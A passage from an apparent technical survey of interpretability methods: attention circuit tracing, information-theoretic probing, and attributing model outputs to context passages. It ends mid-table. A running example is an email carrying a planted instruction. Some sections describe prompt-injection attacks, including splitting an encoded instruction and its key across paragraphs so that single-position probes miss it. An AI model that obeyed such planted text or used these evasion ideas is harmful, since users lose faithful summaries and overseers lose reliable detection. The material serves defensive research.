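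$$\text{IG}_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_{mj} - \sum_l p_l(t)\,c_{ml}\Big)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ are the attention weights when all scores are multiplied by $t$. A candidate that raises every score equally gets a contribution of zero, because it gives position $j$ no advantage over the others.

The resulting circuits are much smaller than the earlier method's. The table shows the average number of connections for indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the correct one of two names) and for two other tasks.

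| Task | Model | Earlier method | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |

A smaller circuit is easier to study but not necessarily more accurate. The smaller ACC++ circuits matched reference circuits from earlier research about as well as the larger ones did. Removing the selected signals lowers the calculated attention weight by design, but it may not change the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately on indirect object identification and found that changing the selected signals affected performance more than changing random ones.

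The threshold is a rule of thumb, set between $1.5/d$ and $2.5/d$ when $d$ positions are available. At $2.5/d$, it is 0.125 for a sentence of 20 tokens but 0.0025 for an email of 1,000 tokens, so the method would have to explain many very small attention weights on the email. The tasks in the table all use short sentences.

To see what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one from passages where it was strong. A language model acting as judge then read 20 passages where the signal was strong and 20 chosen at random, and decided which ones fitted the description. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted passages where it was strong significantly more often than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

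The test shows only that a description is better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models. Guessing would give 0.5, and sparse autoencoder features reached 0.76 in earlier work. The largest model had the lowest share of interpretable signals, which is discouraging for work on production models, but three models from different families cannot establish a trend.

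The descriptions can still reveal differences that a list of heads would miss. In GPT-2 small, the same head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output whichever of the two names comes first, but it finds the name in different ways. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the layer 9 head finds it by this mark. This happens with "Kelly" in a sentence where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone. When the right name comes first, the layer 9 head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

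A trace also stops at MLPs. When Gemma-2 2B answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an MLP in layer 17 wrote a signal at the last position that made a head in layer 18 read from "Dallas". The head then moved "Austin" to the last position. ACC++ identifies the MLP but does not trace what caused it to write the signal.

### Starting from a chosen feature

Researchers can also begin with a property and look for the part of the QK circuit that responds to it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of positions that match on the property with pairs that do not, keeping everything else the same. They average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows which directions the head uses to match that property.

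In a small artificial model with two known properties, swapping the keys' values along these directions moved all of the head's attention from one position to another. The method could not separate the properties properly when the head had too few dimensions for both. Lee and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, where they found directions for categories of words. Because the parts of a score add up, they could calculate how much of it their chosen properties left unexplained. In the email example, a researcher could use this method to test whether a head responds to instructions, but the method would not reveal a property nobody had thought to test.

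### Functions spread over many heads

All of these methods explain one head at a time, although a function may be spread over several. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature in the replacement could move between positions using a mixture of the original heads' attention weights. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary.

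Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces without regard to the boundaries between heads. They trained the pieces so that only a few were necessary for any given input, even when an adversarial procedure chose which of the others to remove. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. An attention score then splits into contributions from pairs of pieces instead of pairs of features. One pair detects the word "it" together with certain forms of the verb "to be".

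Luger and colleagues suspected that larger models also spread functions over heads, but had no confirmed example. They wanted to find a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear when several are viewed together. If a response to planted instructions worked this way, a search for one suspicious head could miss it.

### Moving a head's attention to change the answer

If the position a head reads from matters, redirecting the head should change the model's answer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, using an experiment on whether models can report changes to their own internal states. They showed a model ten labelled words and added a concept vector to the state at one of them, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". On average, it named the right position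 in 54% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

The researchers then replaced the output of each head at the last position with its output from a run without the added vector. For most heads, this made almost no difference. In each model, the largest drops in accuracy came from one or two heads in a single layer. The researchers call these router heads. They read mainly from the token after the altered word, so that token served as a relay position.

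When Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to put all their weight on the token after a different word, the models often named that word's position:

| Model | Named the new position | Named the altered position | Answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 4% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36% | 28% | 31% |

This is strong evidence that the router heads' attention helps determine the answer in Qwen and Llama. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which still named the altered position more often than the new one when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order. Forcing all of a head's attention weight onto one token is also a more extreme change than the added vector normally causes.

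Other heads affected whether the model reported a change at all. Zou and colleagues selected 32 of these "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an unaltered run, Qwen answered "none" in 82% of trials, up from 38%. Supplying router outputs from an altered run did not fully reverse this. Information about the position could therefore reach the last position without appearing in the answer.

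How strongly a change in the keys matches the gate heads' queries may also help explain why some changes attract attention. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts that they located poorly. For the well-located concepts, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but its match with the gate heads' queries was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. They have not yet changed this match directly to test whether it controls which concepts a model reports.

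## Measuring information flow in bits

Attention weights, vector lengths and changes in a model's answers all describe a route, but they are hard to compare. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit. A researcher could in principle report that a state at the end of an email carries 0.8 bits about whether a price went up, and that one layer supplied 0.3 of those bits. But such figures depend on what extracts the information and how much data is available for the estimate.

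### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a property is before anyone looks at the evidence. If a property $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes/no property that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, and a property with four equally likely values has 2 bits. If 10% of the emails in a collection contain a planted instruction, the entropy of whether an email contains one is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is right 90% of the time.

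Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second variable $R$ removes:

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid R)$$

Here $H(Y\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $R$ is known. Suppose half of the emails announce a price increase and half a price cut, and a signal gives the right direction 90% of the time in both cases. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the signal carries 0.53 bits. A signal that is right half the time carries no information. One that is always wrong carries the full bit, since anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse its answer.

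Conditional mutual information is what $R$ adds for someone who already knows a third variable $B$:

$$I(Y;R\mid B) = H(Y\mid B) - H(Y\mid B,R)$$

If $R$ is a copy of $B$, it adds nothing, however informative it is by itself.

All of these quantities are averages over a collection of texts. For a single email with fixed text, they are all zero because nothing is uncertain.

### Why mutual information is not enough

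Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe is really an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a model's states and a property. They then showed that this leads to an awkward result. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, any function $c$ of a variable satisfies

$$I(Y;R) \ge I(Y;c(R))$$

Processing can lose information but never add any, so BERT's states can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence. They don't contain less either, because two different sentences almost never produce the same vectors.

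Across 11 languages, Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's states with a control that gave the probe only the word itself. BERT produced a higher estimate than the control for part of speech in only five languages. It produced a higher estimate for the grammatical relation between two words in all 11, but by at most 12%. They concluded that anyone estimating mutual information should use the most powerful probe available, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

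Mutual information can include information that a model has no way to use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version because the definition allows unlimited computation, including whatever is needed to break the encryption. A transformer can process a state only with its remaining layers. Since softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, changing one word of an email will usually change the last position's state at least slightly. That state may therefore have high mutual information with almost everything in the email, even if the differences are too small for any later layer to use.

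The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, but a single position can gain information because attention heads bring it from other positions. Voita, Sennrich and Titov tracked the information at single positions in an early study, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). The model's state at each position had 512 numbers, too many to count combinations directly, so they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens and sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens.

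In a left-to-right language model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In a model that fills in missing words, such as BERT, information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the recovered information came from other positions. This is less certain because the clustering discards fine detail, so information could stay at a position throughout and reappear in the results only when it became prominent enough to affect the clusters.

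Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, found a similar late decline in OPT-2.7B, another left-to-right model. They trained a linear decoder to recover a text's tokens from the model's states and used its accuracy $P$ to set a lower limit on the average mutual information per token:

$$P\log_2(|V|-1) - H_b(P)$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_b(P)$ is the entropy of a yes/no property with probability $P$. The formula assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and 80% accuracy, it gives about 11 bits per token, which may be more than a token of ordinary text contains. If the lower limit falls, the linear decoder is recovering less, but the information may still be present.

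### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the limits of the decoder part of the definition. A researcher first chooses a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big]$$

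$f[r](y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct value $y$ after seeing the state $r$. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predictors that do not see the state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R)$$

Researchers normally train a probe by minimising the loss in this formula, so ordinary probing already estimates usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that mutual information is generally hard to compute, and that restricting the predictors makes the calculation practical.

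Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through processing. Suppose a state contains two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property is whether they are equal. The mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can do no better than chance, so it extracts 0 bits. If an MLP then writes a third number that is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can extract the whole bit. The MLP has created usable information without reading from any other position.

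The choice of predictors is a hypothesis about what information the rest of the model can use. Linear probes are a reasonable match for attention heads, whose queries, keys and values are linear functions of the normalised state. Linear probes may underestimate what an MLP can use.

### What a layer adds

Some of what a probe finds in a deep layer was already obvious from the words. Hewitt and colleagues therefore defined a conditional form of usable information:

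$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,R)$$

They train two probes to estimate it. One receives the baseline $B$ and the state $R$, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the state.

A balanced yes/no property has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe on the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) leaves 0.7 bits of uncertainty, and a probe that also receives a deeper layer leaves 0.4, the deeper layer adds 0.3 bits of information. Researchers more often train a probe on the deeper layer alone and compare it with the embedding probe. If the deeper-layer probe leaves 0.8 bits, because the layer has lost some of the information in the embeddings, this comparison gives −0.1 bits and misses the 0.3 bits of new information.

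Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embeddings. The table shows how many bits each layer added, as measured by the two methods.

| Property | Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Separate probes | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | Separate probes | 0.99 | 0.81 |
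| Grammatical relation | Conditional | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Half of the part-of-speech information that appeared to be lost between the layers was also in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, separate probes suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the upper layers, but the information not available from the embeddings lasted much longer. For names and sentiment, the conditional method led to the same conclusions as separate probes.

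A probe for planted instructions needs the same correction, because words such as "ignore" or "instead" may reveal the instruction before the model has processed anything.

### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, such as counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is what the full input could predict. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and calculates the share of it that the probe recovers:

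$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For properties with separate categories, accuracy takes the place of $R^2$. Garg applied this to four well-known claims about what language models represent, with mixed results:

| Property | Measure | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | $R^2$ | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
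| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The Othello floor uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips that later moves cause. The linear probe for black and white falls below this floor, but the probe for "mine" and "theirs" is far above it, which supports the claim that the model tracks the board. The New York probes may rely on borough names and numbers in the text. The conversations in the last row were role-played to reveal the user's attributes, so they can't show whether the model represents those attributes.

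The ceiling matters when researchers compare different sets of data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task where the floor and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, the probe's $R^2$ for the total weight the studies deserve fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Its share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The drop in $R^2$ therefore did not show that the model's states had become less informative. The conditional method would not have shown this, because the gain over the baseline fell by about half.

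Garg could not estimate ceilings for the published language-model probes, except for Othello, where the moves determine the board. For the others, the calculation used a ceiling of 1, the highest possible value, which can make a probe's share look too small. The floors could also rise if someone found a better simple description of the text.

### Where a fact becomes available

Usable information measures how well the best probe performs but not how much data it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count both. Imagine that a sender and a receiver each have the model's states, but only the sender knows the correct labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. In one version, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next label. The total cost is

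$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t\mid r_t,\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the probe after training on all earlier labels. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes this method alongside a second one, which adds the cost of describing the probe to the cost of its errors.

Without a probe, encoding 1,000 balanced yes/no labels takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe at one layer learns the property after a few examples, and the total is 150 bits. A probe at another layer becomes just as accurate but needs hundreds of examples, and the total is 450 bits. Both probes are equally accurate, but the shorter description length at the first layer shows that the property is easier to extract there. Voita and Titov found description-length results more stable than those of standard probes. Hewitt and colleagues note that the researcher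 still has to choose a type of probe.

Running probes at every position and layer maps where a fact becomes available. The table shows an invented example for emails that announce either a price increase or a price cut. Each figure is the usable information, in bits, about which one the email announces.

| Layer | At "increase" or "cut" | At the end of the paragraph | At the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
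| Embeddings | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The information seems to reach the end of the paragraph by layer 8 and the last position between layers 16 and 24. The map does not show which earlier position it came from to reach the last one, since both still held it at layer 16. Blocking the connection from each in turn could help to identify the source. The map also does not prove that the information arrived in those layers, since an MLP may have made information that was already there usable, as in the example with the two numbers. Probing the state before and after each attention step would help to distinguish these cases.

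### Information about tokens still to come

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied whether small models plan ahead by measuring the mutual information between different parts of a model's computation. Unlike probing, this doesn't require a labelled property. They trained a compression network to assign each group of states one of a limited number of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

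In models trained on an artificial grammar, the states on the prompt contained the most information about the first token the model would write, and about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. But in models trained to find a path through a network, when the path had two intermediate stops, the states on the prompt contained more information about the second stop than about the first.

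Each network had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model trained on next-token prediction found one correct path, its prompt states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

The result about later stops is weak evidence of planning. The prompt largely determines the path, so even a model that computed each stop only on reaching it could show mutual information between the prompt and later stops. The comparison with the decoy is better evidence that the model processes correct paths differently before it starts to answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning and rely only on comparisons within an experiment. The absolute values depend partly on the number of codes, since 64 codes can carry at most 6 bits.

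Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also divided web texts into blocks of 16 positions. The most recent block had the most information about the state that determined the next token. Once they took the last position's code into account, the other 15 positions in that block added only about 0.3 on a normalised scale, much less than the block as a whole. They conclude that the model relies mainly on its most recent computations. But the last position may hold information from the other 15, and conditioning on it would then remove their contribution from the count.

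### When neither connection carries the fact alone

Measuring one state at a time can miss information completely. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) asked what it means for information about a message $M$ to flow along a connection. They studied networks in general, with neuroscience mainly in mind. Suppose $M$ is a random bit and $Z$ is another, independent random bit. One connection carries $Z$, and the other carries $M$ XOR $Z$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

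| $M$ | $Z$ | $M$ XOR $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever value the second connection carries, $M$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each connection therefore has zero mutual information with $M$, but anyone who sees both can work $M$ out:

$$I(M;Z)=0 \qquad I(M;\,M\text{ XOR }Z)=0 \qquad I(M;\,M\text{ XOR }Z\mid Z)=1$$

If flow required a connection to be informative by itself, the message would disappear from the network and then reappear where the two connections meet. Conditioning on one other connection solves this example but fails if two random bits mask the message. Conditioning on all other connections fails if a copy of $M$ XOR $Z$ and a copy of $Z$ also travel elsewhere, because then neither original adds anything. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore define information about $M$ as flowing on a connection $E$ if there is any set $S$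 of other connections at the same step for which

$$I(M;X_E\mid X_S) > 0$$

Here $X_E$ is what the connection carries, and $S$ may be empty. They prove that if a node's output depends on $M$, an unbroken path of such connections leads from the input to that node. The framework assumes that the random influences on different nodes are independent, but the words in an email are not independent of each other.

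By this definition, information about $M$ also flows on the connection that carries $Z$, although $Z$ was generated without reference to $M$. We can't tell the two connections apart by observation alone, because their roles are interchangeable. We can tell them apart by changing $M$ while keeping $Z$ fixed, which alters only the connection that carries $M$ XOR $Z$. The flows out of a node can also add up to more than the flow into it, because the node can send the same information along several connections at once.

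An attacker could exploit the same structure by placing an encoded instruction in one paragraph of an email and the key in another. Probes on either paragraph alone might not detect the instruction, but a later position that reads from both could recover it. A linear probe might miss the instruction even when given the states from both paragraphs, just as it could not detect whether two numbers were equal.

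Testing the definition directly is impractical for a large model. With 20 other connections, there are already 1,048,576 sets to check, and a single layer can have thousands of connections to the last position alone. Researchers who look for joint information usually check only pairs.

### How pairs of heads combine information

Partial information decomposition splits what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide about a target into four parts:

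$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. In the XOR example, all the information is synergistic.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of this to pairs of attention heads. They recorded the length of each head's output vector while models wrote 100-token responses, then measured how the two lengths in each pair jointly predicted the pair's lengths at the next token. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and redundancy dominated the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

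Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. Adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy least. When a small mathematics model was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, updating only the synergistic half of its heads worked better than updating a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs each. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

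Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same approach to separate heads that combine information from heads that preserve it. They recorded head activity on ten school mathematics problems and reported a similar pattern in five models, although its location varied. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the combining heads were in the early to middle layers. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first, and slowest when they removed the preserving heads first.

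Zhang and colleagues also tested word sequences with the same pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained linear probes to recognise the pattern from what each layer added to the residual stream. In the middle layers, probes trained on one vocabulary worked best on the other, and the individual words were also harder to identify there. This is more direct evidence that these layers extract relations between words, because the two vocabularies have no words in common.

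The synergy scores are harder to interpret, partly because a head can copy something completely different without its output changing length. The scores also measure how well two heads' activity predicts their own later activity, not whether the heads combine information about a particular fact. They could not show, for instance, that a head had combined the user's request with the planted sentence. Both studies also drew their random comparison heads from other layers as well, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the middle layers in general.

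Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy. Both studies build on a definition that sets it to the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources provide about the target. Suppose the target is a pair of independent bits and each source carries a different one. Each source provides 1 bit, so the definition counts 1 bit as redundant and the remaining bit as synergistic. But the sources share no information, and each bit can be read from a single source.

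### Estimation error

Even a well-chosen measure has to be estimated from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's expected loss on new data is the true remaining uncertainty plus an error that is never negative:

$$\text{probe loss} = H(Y\mid R) + \text{error}$$

A single probe tends to underestimate mutual information, but the difference between two probes can be too high or too low. Suppose the true remaining uncertainty is 0.7 bits given the embeddings alone and 0.4 bits given both the embeddings and the deeper layer. If the first probe reaches a loss of 0.72 bits and the second, which has more inputs to learn from, reaches only 0.50, the layer appears to add 0.22 bits instead of 0.3. Larger errors could make the estimate negative, even though extra information can't increase the true uncertainty.

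Counting codes tends to produce the opposite error, because chance coincidences look like shared information. Two unrelated codes with 100 equally common values each will appear to share about 0.07 bits in a sample of 100,000 pairs, and far more in a smaller sample. Voita and colleagues had 10,000 clusters and 1,000 tokens, giving twice as many possible combinations as occurrences. They warned that such estimates are difficult and used other methods for the rest of their analysis. Usable information is easier to estimate, and Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error, but the result applies only to the chosen set of predictors.

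### Bits available and bits used

Even a perfect estimate would measure the information available in a state, which the model may never use, as with the quotient in Darade and Thorat's transformers. Suppose researchers add a planted instruction to a random half of a set of emails, and a probe at the last position extracts almost the full bit about whether an email contains it. If the summaries omit the price increase for 60% of the emails with the instruction and 50% of those without, then whether a summary omits the increase carries only 0.007 bits about the instruction, so nearly all of the available information is missing from this part of the output.

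The small figure also understates the practical effect, since the instruction causes a net increase of one omission per ten emails. Because the figure is an average, researchers can't use it to tell which omissions the instruction caused. For a single email, they can instead measure how much a passage changes the probability of the answer.

The instruction could change individual summaries even if the states that determine the summary shared zero bits of mutual information with the instruction's presence. It might cause the omission in some emails and prevent it in equally many others, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Similarly, in the XOR example, changing $M$ while $Z$ stays fixed always changes $M$ XOR $Z$, although $M$ and $M$ XOR $Z$ share no information. A probe that extracts zero bits is even weaker evidence that the instruction has no effect, because the model's later layers may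 be able to use information that the probe can't.

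## Tracing an output back to the passages it used

Someone investigating a suspicious summary usually wants to know which part of the email produced it, which is a simpler question than what happened inside the model. The most direct test is to delete a passage and measure how much less likely the model is to produce the same summary.

### Removing a passage

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this problem context attribution. If $C$ is the context, $Q$ the user's request and $R$ the response the model gave, the effect of a passage $s$ is the drop in the response's log-probability when $s$ is removed:

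$$\text{drop}(s) = \log p(R\mid C, Q) - \log p(R\mid C \setminus s,\, Q)$$

The model processes the original response with the shortened context and does not have to write a new one. $p(R\mid C\setminus s, Q)$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token of that response. With base-2 logarithms, the drop in log-probability is in bits, and a drop of 1 bit means that removing the passage halves the response's probability.

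The table shows invented figures for the email whose summary leaves out the price increase. Real summaries have far smaller probabilities, since each is the product of many token probabilities.

| Passage removed | Probability of the same summary | Drop in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | |
| Greeting | 0.02 | 0 |
| Planted sentence | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| Paragraph about delivery dates | 0.0001 | 7.6 |

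The planted sentence made this summary four times as likely. The paragraph about delivery dates had much more influence, as it should, because the summary reports those dates. Since a summary has to draw on the document, whether a passage's influence is a problem depends on what the passage is and what the user asked for.

An omission is hard to trace because it leaves no words in the summary to score. One option is to score the whole summary, as here. Another is to score a sentence the model did not write, such as "Prices will rise in March", and check whether removing the planted sentence makes that sentence more likely.

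Deleting a passage blocks every route from it, including those through relay positions, but does not show which route mattered. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions John, then Charlie, and then something "he" does. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead.

The drop also differs from an ordinary citation, which points to text that supports a statement. If the model learned a fact in training, the passage that states it may have a drop near zero. A passage that the model misread can have a large drop even though it supports nothing in the response.

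### Context against memory

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a related score, which covers every possible answer to a question and not only the one the model gave. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is

$$\psi(c) = \sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

Each term is the change in one answer's log-probability when the context is added, weighted by that answer's probability with the context. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris 90% and London 10%, but gives Paris 20% and London 80% after reading a context that claims the capital is London. In natural logarithms, London gains 2.08 and Paris loses 1.50, so the score is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 1.36 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A false document can score as high as a true one. If $p(a\mid q)$ is the average over a collection of contexts, then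 the average score over that collection is the mutual information between context and answer.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the place where a model chooses between the two sources. They gave models a context such as "Paris is in England", a question about where Paris is, and an instruction either to follow the context or to ignore it. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 could do both with 85 to 95% accuracy. To narrow down the layers, the researchers patched attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed only in the instruction. In each model they then found a single direction $u$, in a single layer, that encodes the choice. To intervene on such a direction, one replaces the state's component along it with a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest alone:

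$$\tilde{x} = x + (c - u\cdot x)\,u$$

The same direction worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning, and on prompts with no instruction about the context. Models that were better at the task separated the two choices more clearly along this direction.

This control is surprisingly simple, but probably too coarse for an email assistant, which should take facts from an email and ignore any commands in it. The experiments contrast the whole context with memory, so they don't show that the direction could separate one part of an email from another.

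### Many passages at once

Deleting passages one at a time takes a run of the model for each. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences together:

1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and compute the probability $p$ of the original response.
2. Repeat this with new random deletions, 32 times in all.
3. Fit a linear formula to the results, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if it went:

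$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Lasso, the fitting procedure, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows with the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences in the context. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

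Attributing a response this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, although the runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response. On three sets of questions and news articles, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat methods based on deleting one sentence at a time, gradients, or average attention weights. Average attention came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did badly in Phi-3-mini.

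Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on successful prompt injections. It ranked the injected sentence first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 algorithmically optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one miss, the injection was an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The rest of the answer came from the article, so other sentences had more influence on the response as a whole. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the top-ranked sentence described a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injected text, so ContextCite had found the real cause.

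AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, moves most of the cost to a single round of training. It scores a passage by the attention it receives from the response, but gives each head its own learned coefficient:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

$A_{lh}(s)$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on the passage, averaged over the response's tokens. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and blocked random parts of each context in every layer and head, 32 times per example, which takes about 64,000 runs. They then fitted $\theta$ so that the scores predicted the effect of the blocking. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half a run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate formula to each response with many deletions, even in Phi-3.5-mini,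 where average attention did badly.

Some attention heads are more useful than others for tracing an output to the passages it used. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football kicker's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the distances of his three field goals, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated text. The head with the largest learned coefficient also attended to words that looked relevant to the answer. But AT2 only predicts the effect of a deletion. If a new task relies on different heads, the old coefficients may point to the wrong passages.

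### Redundant passages

All of these scores become less reliable when two passages can each produce the same answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) describes a model that is asked when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One passage reports the date, and another is a planted instruction to output that same date. Removing either one barely changes the output, because the other is still there.

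The opposite problem arises when two passages work only together. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" answer a question about Alice and Charlie, but neither does so alone. In the simplest version of each case, the model gives the answer with a probability of either 0 or 1, and each passage gets these scores:

| Score for each passage | Either passage is enough | Both are necessary |
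|---|---|---|
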